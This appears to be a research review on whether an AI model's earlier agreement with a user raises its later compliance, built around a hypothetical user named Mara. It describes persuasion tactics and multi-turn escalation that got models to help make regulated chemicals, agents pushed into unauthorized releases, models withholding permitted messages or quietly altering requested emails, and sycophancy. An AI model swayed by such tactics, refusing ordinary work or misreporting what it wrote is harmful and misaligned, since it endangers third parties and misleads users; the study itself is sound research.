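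Wang and Koch conclude that a model defends a position because it committed to it a round earlier. Their method doesn't support this, because each challenge was a separate prompt that repeated the planted line and added an argument, with no record of the model having adopted the answer. The survival rates show how well the line holds up against an argument, not whether adopting a position strengthens a model's attachment to it. The rates also depended little on who had supposedly given the answer. In GPT-4o, the rate was about 24% whether the line named the model, the user or another AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models defend a view because it is theirs.

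Another of their studies tested whether models would keep a first answer they had actually given when put under social pressure. A model gave its opinion, read arguments from three copies of itself that had been assigned positions, and then answered again. When two of the three disagreed with it, the five more capable models lost majority confidence in their original answer in 7% of trials, compared with 69% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. When all three disagreed, the figures were 42% and 92%. The study had no version that hid the first answer from the model, so we can't tell whether the more capable models were standing by what they had said or simply still held the same opinion.

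### From a mild verdict to a strong one

An assistant might first tell Mara that her partner should have discussed the money with her, and later tell her that he deserves whatever he gets. Wang and Koch provide some indirect evidence on how easily a model could drift like this. They reminded each model of its real answer to a dilemma, then gave it a short argument for an answer on the other side of the scale.

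Most models moved a larger share of the way toward an argued position when it was close to their original answer. In six of the eight models, the average answer moved 31% to 50% of the way when the position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46% and 12%. At those rates, an argument for a position two points away would move it about 0.9 points, and one for a position six points away would move it about 0.7. Three successive arguments, each for a position two points further in the same direction, could move it about 2.8 points in total if each worked as well as the first.

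Nobody has tested whether the steps add up in this way. In these experiments, each model faced a single argument for changing sides. A model that judges Mara's partner more and more harshly stays on the same side, which might make the drift easier. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 did not follow the pattern, and it mostly disappeared on 17 factual questions. The pattern may therefore apply more to what the partner deserves than to whether he took the money.

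### The Putin essays

An experiment based on cognitive dissonance research drew attention to the idea that a model might change its opinion to match its own words. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay praising Vladimir Putin, an essay criticising him, or one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then introduced four questions about Putin as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions.

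In the first study, which had 150 conversations, GPT-4o rated Putin about one standard deviation higher after writing an essay praising him than after writing one about statistics, and about one standard deviation lower after writing one criticising him.

A larger study of 900 conversations added an element of choice, which dissonance researchers consider crucial. In half the conversations, GPT-4o was ordered to write a particular essay. In the other half, it was told that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. People who write an essay against their own views usually change their minds more if they believe they chose to write it, since they can't explain it as following an order.

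| | Average rating after praise | Average rating after criticism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay demanded | +0.85 | −0.91 | 1.76 |
| Apparent free choice | +1.24 | −1.08 | 2.32 |

(The ratings are in standard deviations from the overall average.)

Apparent choice increased the gap by about a third. Lehr and colleagues argue that a model only continuing the tone of its essay should not be affected by whether it had a choice, and they conclude that GPT-4o had acquired something that functions like a human sense of self. To check whether choice had produced more persuasive essays, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how favorable they were to Putin. Taking these ratings into account hardly changed the result.

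However, about three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about writing the essay. Dissonance theory would not predict this, since people's attitudes change little when someone orders them to write the essay. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone may account for part of the effect.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, adding a comparison between essays GPT-4o wrote and essays the user supplied. The model's ratings shifted in the direction of the essay in both cases, so the shift didn't depend on the model having written it. The researchers argue that small changes of wording often alter a model's output in unexpected ways, and that the effect of apparent choice may be another example.

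This is good evidence against treating the basic shift as proof of dissonance. It is weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference, because an effect can occur in both conditions and still be larger in one. The model may also infer the user's views from a user-supplied essay, since someone who hands over glowing praise of Putin may well admire him. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, on which the claim about selfhood mainly rests. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the criticism and present new data that they say invalidate its evidence. They add that they described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and did not claim that it was sentient.

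As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on newer models. The closest work is *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), in which language models played the participants in three classic experiments, including the one where students had to describe a boring task as enjoyable. Agents built around psychological theories of attitude change could reproduce human results, but a "Minimal" comparison agent showed no attitude change in any condition. This suggests that dissonance-like behavior does not appear automatically, although a model playing a participant is different from a model answering as itself.

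If the choice effect is real, an assistant that told Mara "he wronged you" without being asked should be more influenced by those words than one that wrote them because she had asked it to take her side. If tone is what matters, the words should influence both assistants equally.

### When the history of a conversation counts against a request

In ordinary conversations, the user and the model both express views over many messages, and nobody tells the model what it said before. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that long exchanges can shift the opinions models express. Other research has found that giving a model a saved profile of the user can make it more sycophantic, which is a concern for assistants that keep notes between conversations.

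A long history can also make a model less willing to help. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current request. In his main test of models, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing a decision to remove a senior employee named Alex. The model wrote its own replies throughout, so it helped develop the position the two reached. The executive then abruptly reversed course without explanation. For example, after defending the removal, he asked for an email offering Alex his job back.

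The requests themselves were unobjectionable. When Yang sent them to five of the six models without any conversation history, the models wrote all 130 messages. Some models withheld them after the conversations.

| Model | Wrote the message (of 45) | Questioned the decision and held back | Refused outright | Messages with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 38 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
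| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 2 | 17 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 8 | 3 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 0 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 0 | 1 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 45 |

Claude resisted in both directions. It held back the offer to Alex after a history against him, and held back an announcement ruling out his return after a history in his favor. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted bringing him back, so their own view of the decision seems to have influenced what they did.

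The reasons models gave suggest that they were inferring something about the user. In 44 of the 49 replies that questioned the decision and withheld the message, the model cited the executive's earlier statements or commitments, so it appeared to be holding him to his words rather than defending its own. Kimi also wrote the message less often when the executive had wavered earlier (4 times in 15) than when he had been firm (8 times in 15), perhaps because his reversal looked like another passing doubt.

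But a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behavior, and the executive's views and the model's advice developed together. To separate their effects, Yang would have needed some conversations in which the executive said the same things and the model stayed neutral. Some of this resistance could also come from the model continuing the conversation's tone, since a warm letter inviting Alex back is unlikely to follow ten rounds of argument against him.

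GPT-5.5 shows that a model can keep a view from earlier in a conversation without acting on it. It wrote all 45 messages, and each time the executive then asked whether there was anything else he should hear, it gave an opinion based on their earlier discussion. An assistant could do the same with its verdict on Mara's partner.

These results don't show that a history of agreement makes a model more willing to help. In Yang's conversations, the history always conflicted with the request, and the models already wrote every message when there was no history, so their compliance could not rise. The results do suggest that the effect of agreement depends on what the user and the model agreed about. Suppose Mara has insisted for ten messages that she wants to settle things quietly, and the assistant has praised her restraint. The assistant might then be more reluctant to write a frightening message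 than if she had asked for one at the start. If she has instead spent those messages saying that he should suffer, the same request would fit the conversation.

Yang also found that a model could produce what looked like the requested message while changing its substance. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email informing the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained an email that stated his decision faithfully. In another 36, the email described the decision as a pause or delay in the company's plans to go public, and the remaining 45 didn't provide the email. Yang then gave 60 people who had asked to cancel an investment a letter that only suspended it, and 45 of them sent it. Anyone measuring whether an assistant helps Mara would therefore have to read what it wrote. A polite request for a meeting shouldn't count as compliance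 if she asked for a threat, and she might send it without noticing the difference.

### Separating the explanations for a grievance

Experiments that change only the name attached to an answer give the best evidence that models favor their own words. The best evidence that they also follow the surrounding text comes from the essays that users supplied. An experimenter could combine these methods in a group chat between Mara, her assistant and a second AI. The sentence "He took your money and then lied about it" would appear under the assistant's name in some conversations and under the second AI's in others, while Mara's messages stayed the same. If the assistant helped more only when the sentence appeared under its own name, consistency would be the likely reason.

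To test whether tone matters, the assistant could express the same indignation about something irrelevant to the request, such as a bank that kept Mara on hold for three hours. If it then helped more with the address than it did after a calm reply, a verdict on her partner could not be the cause. To test whether the assistant's inferences about Mara matter, a friend could take over the conversation and ask for the address. The assistant's verdict would still be in the transcript, but anything it had inferred about Mara's character would be less relevant.

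Long conversations might blur these distinctions, because models don't always keep track of who said what. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a model that blamed the user alone for a problem in a document they had written together. This is a single case from Bensen's own work, but a similar mistake could affect Mara if the assistant came to treat its own "he brought this on himself" as something she had told it. It would then count its earlier opinion as part of her account.

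## What an earlier yes or no does to the next request

Several experiments have measured whether a chat model grants a request after granting or refusing an earlier one. None involves a grievance, but unlike the experiments on planted opinions, they measure how often models help. They also test whether a cooperative start alone makes a model more compliant.

### Seven principles of influence

Robert Cialdini, who explains the foot-in-the-door effect by people's desire to be consistent, sorts methods of persuasion into seven principles. He and his co-authors tested all seven on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They asked for help making six regulated chemicals, chosen because models sometimes helped with them and sometimes didn't. For each principle, they wrote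 one version of the request that used it and a control version that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, chemical, principle and version, 126,000 in total.

Compliance averaged 35.3% in the control versions and 51.3% in the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already granted a similar, easier request | 47% | 83% | +36 |
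| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| Social proof | A claim that other people do the same | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Authority | A request from an expert | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Scarcity | A sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | A bigger favor done for the model | 24% | 31% | +7 |

Each principle raised compliance in each of the three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the size of each effect depended on how they worded the request.

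In the control column, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the wording, although every control asked for the same six things without using a persuasive principle. The commitment control, which was the request alone, got 47% compliance. The controls for authority, unity, liking and reciprocity added a neutral introduction and got only 19% to 25%. The persuasive versions of those four got 26% to 45%, still less than the request alone. The researchers did not design these conditions to be compared with each other, but each figure comes from 9,000 conversations with the same models and chemicals.

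Liking and unity are the two principles most similar to taking Mara's side. If an endorsement works only by making the conversation warmer, its effect is probably about as small as that of praise. Praise may have had so little effect partly because models sometimes recognized it as a tactic. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a tactic. An endorsement might arouse less suspicion because the assistant writes it rather than the user.

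Unity is a closer match, because siding with someone in a dispute creates an "us" and a "them". In one example from Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Haiku 4.5's compliance for one chemical rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a sister instead of a stranger. The average increase across all models and chemicals was about a third as large.

### The pilot on an older model

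An earlier version of the study found larger effects. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The seven principles raised average compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment raised it from 19% to 100% for the insult and from less than 1% to 100% for the drug.

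The pilot's unity test partly resembles Mara's case. In both versions, the user made the same complaint that few people understood them. In the persuasive version, the user added only that the model did understand them and felt like family. GPT-4o mini then delivered the insult 47% of the time, compared with 2% without the addition. But the user declared the bond in this test, whereas in Mara's case the assistant would declare it by taking her side. A requested insult is also much less serious than a threat to a third person.

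The researchers then tried five other requests in 70,000 more conversations, and the average increase fell to 28 points. With GPT-4o, a larger model, the principles raised compliance in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the model already complied almost always or almost never.

The drop from the pilot's 39 points to the later study's 16 could have more than one explanation. The researchers think newer models are harder to persuade, which fits their report that these models sometimes notice the tactics. But they also changed the requests and rewrote the messages, and the pilot's results depended heavily on wording. Without any persuasion, GPT-4o mini explained how to make the same drug between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on which control message it received. The 99.9% was in the control for liking, so praise could barely raise it.

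### Earlier help and earlier agreement

In the commitment condition, the conversation began with a similar but easier request and a full answer, followed by the request the researchers were studying. A model that had said yes once became much more likely to say yes again, which seems to support the licensing effect, but its first yes was an act of help. According to Jordan, the researchers scripted that first answer.

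A full answer to an earlier, similar request gives the model an example of what sort of request gets answered in this conversation and in how much detail. The model could comply again by continuing the pattern, without anything like a wish to be consistent. Lehr and colleagues report that critics of their Putin experiment called its results "context window effects", meaning roughly that the earlier text had carried over into the ratings, and the same description might fit here. Telling the user "He wronged you" provides no such example, because it doesn't show the assistant looking up an address or writing a threat.

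The two effects also have different baselines. In the notation used for the licensing effect, Meincke and colleagues measured

commitment effect = P(help | easier request, full answer, request) − P(help | request)

The licensing effect compares two conditions that both include the user's complaint and differ only in the assistant's reply to it. The commitment effect compares conditions that differ in three ways at once, because one adds an earlier message from the user, an earlier exchange and an earlier act of help. In the invented table for Mara, this would be like comparing only the first and last rows. Isolating the effect of the help would have required a third version in which the user made the same easier request and the assistant replied neutrally without granting it.

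The commitment result is more relevant to Mara's list of requests than to her complaint. By the time she asks for the frightening message, the assistant may already have written a demand letter and a statement to the clients. If the result applies here, writing those documents could raise the assistant's compliance more than anything it said about who was at fault. A test of the licensing effect should therefore put the borderline request after the endorsement with no other help in between.

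Jordan reports that commitment raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% in GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% in Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 15.9 points in Haiku 4.5, where it ranked fifth among the seven principles. Jordan takes this as a sign that the best technique varies from model to model. However, the published averages imply that Haiku already complied with about 82% of the bare requests. An increase of 15.9 points would have taken it to about 98%, leaving little room for a larger increase.

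All these percentages include partial answers that left out essential details such as quantities. Jordan also points out that GPT-5 mini graded the replies, including its own, although its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters.

Research on multi-turn jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safeguards over several messages, also finds that gradual escalation makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Part of this increase may come from repeated attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a method can do better simply because it has a larger search budget. For example, if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time, even if the model's earlier replies had no influence.

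### What one harmless question does

Jordan's experiment better tests whether any cooperative start makes a model more compliant. Its 60 final requests each ask for a negative opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind is worst in some respect. Each request is presented alone, after a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution, after a refusal on an unrelated topic, or after a refusal of a much more extreme version of the request. Jordan ran each request ten times per condition on nine models.

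| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
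| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

(The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate comparison, in which the rates for the request alone and for the larger version differed from these by about 2 points at most.)

Answering the harmless question lowered compliance in every model, by an average of 17.8 points. The smallest drops were in Opus 4.8 (4 points) and Opus 4.5 (6 points), which already complied so rarely that their rates had little room to fall. Haiku 4.5 went from granting almost a third of the requests to almost none. The question was neither hostile nor suspicious, so if any cooperative start made a model more willing to comply, at least some of these rates should have risen.

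Both studies used the same version of GPT-5 mini. Its compliance doubled after it had fully answered a similar request in the commitment condition, and fell by three-quarters after it had answered Jordan's harmless question. Both conversations began with a helpful answer on a related subject, so being helpful can't explain the increase. The most likely difference is that only the answer in the commitment condition provided the same kind of thing the user requested at the end. This comparison is loose because the two studies ended with very different requests and graded the replies differently.

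Jordan also tried requests that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes granted, taken from public collections that developers use to test refusals. With these, answering a harmless question first made no difference or raised compliance slightly. The large drop may therefore be specific to requests for a negative opinion. Perhaps a factual exchange sets an impartial tone, and naming the worst institution of its kind then seems out of place.

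Answering a factual question about an industry is also very different from comforting someone who has lost her savings. Jordan's results are evidence against the idea that any friendly start makes a model more compliant, but sympathy might still have that effect.

Haiku 4.5's results show why the licensing effect needs to be measured against an acknowledgement. After refusing a larger version of the request, the model granted 13.8% of requests, 16 points lower than when the request came alone but 13.5 points higher than after a harmless question.

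### How models respond after refusing

Having first refused a larger request raised Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 points, slightly more than the 33 points in the original zoo-trip experiment. It also raised compliance on Opus 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 by 14 to 26 points, but lowered it on GPT-5.6 sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15.5 to 23.0 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest models from OpenAI and Google were among those whose compliance fell.

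Part of the gain on Opus 5 comes from conversations in which it had already partly complied with the larger request. The judges scored its first reply as an outright refusal in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the others, it provided some of what the user asked for, then granted the smaller request at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after outright refusals. But even when Jordan counted only outright refusals, compliance was 27 or 34 points higher than when the same requests were asked alone, depending on how the conversations were weighted.

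Refusing an unrelated request first lowered compliance with the next one on five models, made little difference on two, and raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Asking for less therefore seems to help with every model, but on some the gain is too small to offset the drop caused by the first refusal.

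Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy stated in its previous reply, so the effect on the next request depends on how much that reply covered. When Opus 5 refused one of these requests asked on its own, it nearly always said it didn't know enough. A model that refuses to produce an "objective" ranking for that reason can still give a hedged opinion. Suppose Mara asks for a complete file on her ex-partner and the assistant declines because it can't confirm the facts. It could then tell her what it thinks of his conduct without contradicting itself. If it declined because the file could help someone track him down, the same reason would rule out giving her just his address.

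An endorsement might be similarly limited in scope. If so, an assistant that has told the user "He stole from you" should be more willing to say the same in the statement to clients, but no more willing to write a threat or find an address. If an endorsement instead makes a model more compliant in general, the assistant should be more willing to help with all three.

Offers of help could complicate a test of how an earlier refusal affects the next request. Opus 5 ended 90% of its refusals of the larger request with an offer to do something else, compared with 66% for Haiku 4.5. The smaller request was much more likely to succeed when the offer had covered it. But this link disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the smaller request asked for and whether the model had really refused the larger one. The offer may therefore not have caused the success.

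### Judgments and usable content

The gains in compliance after a refusal appeared only in Jordan's requests for opinions. On the requests from public collections, no model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points, though that figure comes from only 30 requests. More than nine in ten of the refused requests in those collections were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or text to send, while the 60 opinion requests were only for a judgment.

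To test whether this difference mattered, Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models sometimes refused and had a model rewrite them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan tried each rewrite four times, and the models never refused 263 of them. Because Jordan had chosen the originals partly for having been refused, some would have been refused less often on a second try anyway, but chance alone should have produced only about 29 with no refusals in four attempts. Jordan did not test rewrites that still asked for usable content, so the rewording itself may explain some of the drop in refusals, though it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

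A smaller analysis across six models found a difference in the same direction. After a model refused a larger request, compliance rose by 20.5 points for requests for a judgment or an explanation and fell by 11.7 points for requests for usable content. Each figure comes from only one conversation per request and condition, and in a separate analysis of 39 requests for judgments or explanations, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Jordan therefore relies on these results only for the direction of the difference.

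All five of Mara's requests are for things she could use, so a harsher opinion of her partner may not make the assistant more willing to grant them. The assistant would probably explain how people serve court papers on someone whose address they don't know, whatever it had said about the theft. But in the commitment condition, where models had already provided something similar, compliance with requests for usable content rose from 47% to 83%.

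In one of Jordan's smaller tests, Haiku 4.5 received 88 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they served the user or other people. It refused 77% of the requests that served the user and 75% of those that served others, a difference well within chance. So although Mara may hope that the assistant will also be swayed by who benefits from its help, a better motive won't necessarily get a request granted. A grievance could still make a difference, because it gives a more specific reason than a mention of who benefits.

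### Reminding a model of what it agreed to

In the experiments so far, the user never mentions the model's earlier reply when making the final request. Mara might well say, "You said yourself that he robbed me, so help me." *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested a reminder like this between two AI agents, models that carry out tasks and can ask for actions such as publishing a document.

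The first agent agreed only to prepare a briefing and have the evidence checked. The second agent later proposed releasing the briefing to outsiders, which the user had not authorized. Boots ran 60 matched pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same agreement, proposal and permissions, but in one the second agent asked the first to consider the proposal on its merits, and in the other it appealed to the earlier agreement.

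The first agent asked for the unauthorized release in 26 of 60 conversations without the appeal and in 58 of 60 with it. The appeal changed the outcome in 32 pairs, always towards the unauthorized request. The agent's factual conclusions about the briefing were correct in both versions, so its only mistake was about what it was allowed to do.

Boots varied what the other party said and kept the agreement fixed, but testing the licensing effect requires varying the agreement and keeping the other party's words fixed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the agreement alone made the agent more compliant. It does raise the possibility that an endorsement has little effect until the user brings it up. If so, an experiment that always ended with a plain request for the address would miss most of the danger. To check, an experimenter could test two final requests after both the endorsement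 and the acknowledgement, one plain and one that cites the assistant's earlier reply. If citing the reply raised compliance much more after an endorsement than after an acknowledgement, the endorsement would be making the appeal more effective. If it raised compliance equally after both, the pressure in Mara's message would be the better explanation.

The size of Boots's effect probably won't carry over to Mara's assistant. The experiment used one small open model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks. The appeal also replaced a sentence that invited the agent to think the proposal over, so removing that invitation could explain some of the difference. According to Boots, the appeal may also have made the proposal seem more relevant or more like an instruction. The first agent had also agreed to do a job, while an assistant that says "he wronged you" has committed only to a claim.

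## Whether a model that agrees more also complies more

An assistant that sides with Mara and then finds her partner's address may do both because it tends to please whoever it is talking to. If so, training that makes it less likely to take her side should also make it more likely to refuse to find the address. If the two behaviors have separate causes, a developer could remove the flattery without changing the compliance. Conversely, training on users' reactions can teach a model to endorse more people who are at fault, and it might also teach the model to help them.

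Knowing whether models that agree more also comply more wouldn't settle whether there is a licensing effect, but it affects how to read comparisons between models. If agreement and compliance had a shared cause, the assistants that endorse the most complaints would also grant the most requests, even without a licensing effect.

### Training a model to flatter less

The most direct test is to change how sycophantic a model is and see whether its refusals change too. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* reports such a test on three Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

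The researchers had each model answer 1,400 requests twice, once as a flatterer and once independently. Some requests came from distressed users making unsupported accusations, which is how Mara's complaint looks to an assistant. The researchers searched each model's internal activity for the feature, or recurring pattern, most strongly associated with the flattering answers. Switching this feature on in the smallest model turned 87.7% of its independent answers into sycophantic ones, so the feature did influence behavior.

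Next, they trained copies of each model on 1,000 flattering replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some copies, they kept the feature switched on throughout training and removed it afterwards. Those copies ended up less sycophantic than the ones trained normally. For example, if imitating the flattering replies takes 10 units of push towards flattery and the added feature supplies 6, training has to build only about 4 into the model, and only those 4 remain once the feature is removed. Pushing the feature the other way during training makes the model learn more flattery.

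In the largest model, keeping the feature on cut sycophantic replies by 53.5 percentage points (from 345 to 131 out of 400) but raised refusals of harmful requests by only 1.7 points (from 237 to 242 out of 296). In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. Making the models more sycophantic didn't reliably reduce refusals either. Refusals stayed level in the 9-billion-parameter model, rose slightly in the largest and fell modestly in the smallest. Randomly chosen features could raise refusals as much as the sycophancy feature did.

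This is good evidence against a single disposition, because the researchers changed the sycophancy themselves, and by a lot. They had also included harmful requests among those they used to find the feature, which should have made a link easier to detect. But the result applies more to Mara's email break-in than to the address, because the researchers kept only the 296 of their 390 requests that were clearly harmful. The requests they dropped included 29 that had both harmful and harmless uses. A tendency to please might matter more for borderline requests, where a model has no firm rule to apply.

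### Adding pressure to the request

A link between agreement and compliance did appear when the researchers repeated the harmful requests with an added emotional appeal, such as "Please be on my side".

| Model | Version | Refused the plain request | Refused with pressure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Original | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| | Trained on flattering replies | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| | Same training, feature on | 75.7% | 75.0% |
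| 9 billion | Original | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| | Trained on flattering replies | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| | Same training, feature on | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35 billion | Original | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| | Trained on flattering replies | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| | Same training, feature on | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The original models all refused more often when the request came with an appeal. Perhaps the appeal looked like a tactic, although praise slightly raised compliance in the experiments by Cialdini and his co-authors. After training on flattering replies, the two larger models refused 13 to 16 points less often with an appeal than without one.

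This training cut refusal under pressure by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest, compared with the original models. Keeping the feature on during training restored more than half of the drop in the middle model and about 95% in the largest, and it raised the smallest model's refusal rate above the original. A tendency to please may therefore have little effect on a plain request but a large effect when the user makes the request a test of loyalty. For example, a flattering assistant might refuse to help Mara get into her partner's email, then agree when she adds that nobody else understands her.

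Flattery may not fully explain this result. The appeals included an instruction to answer directly, so training may have made the models more obedient rather than more eager to please. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusal, and half of the training examples were ordinary instructions. Without a copy trained only on those instructions, we can't tell how much the flattery examples weakened refusal.

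Changing the strength of the feature also had erratic effects. The copies in the table had the feature at a higher strength than those in the earlier test. In the smallest model, the earlier strength lowered refusals of plain requests by 7.1 points, while twice that strength raised them by 33.8 points.

Each conversation was a single message, so the study doesn't test whether an appeal from Mara would work better after the assistant had taken her side.

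### Warmth and excitement

Other training experiments suggest that agreement can rise while refusal stays the same. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but they refused harmful requests at about the same rate.

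On factual questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user gave no personal context, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned being sad. Anger made no clear difference. A warm assistant might therefore be less reliable when Mara is sad than when she is angry.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed sycophancy and refusal together in three small models. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracks arousal, meaning how calm or worked up a text is. Pushing the activity towards excitement made the models more sycophantic and less likely to refuse, and pushing it towards calm had the opposite effect.

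They suggest that this happens through word choice. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", have different emotional associations from words typical of compliance, such as "sure" and "here". A push towards excitement makes the compliant words more likely, and a reply that opens with "sure" usually goes on to help.

If Sun and colleagues are right, an indignant endorsement could raise compliance through its emotional intensity rather than its agreement with the user. "He robbed you and then he lied about it!" and "On your account, he is in the wrong" both take Mara's side, but only the first is indignant. A test of the licensing effect should therefore match the endorsement and the acknowledgement in intensity as well as length. The effect of intensity may be small in practice, because Sun and colleagues altered the models' activity directly, and one indignant sentence in a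 transcript might barely change it.

Their result is compatible with the Qwen experiments, because excitement could increase both agreement and compliance even if reducing agreement doesn't affect compliance. Similarly, alcohol can make someone both talkative and clumsy, but talking less won't improve their balance.

Reducing agreement can also do harm. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy cut a model's agreement with plain facts from 100% to 70% when the prompt was neutral, even though the internal activity behind sycophantic agreement was largely separate from the activity behind agreement with facts. An assistant steered this way might doubt a user who had good evidence of a theft.

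### A correlation in Gemini's replies

Across 8,830 replies from eight Gemini models, Keough found that more sycophantic replies also tended to be more compliant. The correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A positive correlation here means more compliance because the "refusal" scale runs from 1, for a flat refusal, to 5, for doing what the user asked.

Part of this correlation comes from the prompts. Some users demanded praise for their intelligence, and a model that praises them is both flattering and complying. Keough also pooled replies written with and without extra instructions to the models. One instruction was to put truth before agreement and challenge false premises. It lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16 on the 5-point scale and raised the share of replies that refused or challenged the user from 87.7% to 99.9%. Pooling these groups would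 produce a correlation even if sycophancy and compliance were unrelated within each group.

The instruction didn't mention harmful requests, yet refusals and challenges in response to unethical proposals rose from 84.9% to 100%. This suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce agreement and compliance together, at least by telling a model outright to challenge people.

The correlation also depends on who does the scoring. It was 0.23, 0.26 and 0.41 with three other judge models. On the 73 replies that people rated, it was 0.71 with the human scores but only 0.07 with those from Keough's main judge. The raters were few and mostly related to Keough, but they seem to have treated flattering a user and giving in to one as nearly the same thing. People grading an experiment on Mara could make the same mistake and count a sympathetic refusal as partial help. It would be safer to have one group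 of graders score agreement and another score compliance.

In 18.8% of the replies, the model was clearly sycophantic but Keough's judge still recorded a refusal or challenge. One user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office and asked the model to validate this protest. The model said it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest", then refused to back the claim. Many of the other prompts, such as requests to approve of a lifestyle choice, contained nothing harmful to refuse. The figure therefore overstates how often models side with someone and then refuse a real request, but they evidently can do so.

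### Agreeing in words and acting

An assistant could tell Mara it will help and then produce nothing useful, or give her the address without expressing any support. Margolin (2026) measured words and actions separately in *A Push Down the Mountain*. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, played a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a market simulation based on chat transcripts from a real price-fixing lawsuit. A trader at another bank, UBS, kept asking it to help push the price up or down. Moving the price could hurt clients with stop-loss orders, which trigger a trade when the price reaches a set level.

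Margolin ran 260 simulations, each with 46 dated chats. In each simulation, UBS made six of its requests when the agent could trade, and Margolin counted the agent as complying if it traded in the direction UBS wanted. Other chats took place on days without trading, when the agent could only agree or refuse in words.

In the main experiment, UBS made the same requests in five ways. The neutral version of the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added that both banks would lose money if the price stayed up, and the blame version also told the agent "you're the one I need to change that". The gain version mentioned shared profits instead, and the credit version said the agent would be the one to bring them about.

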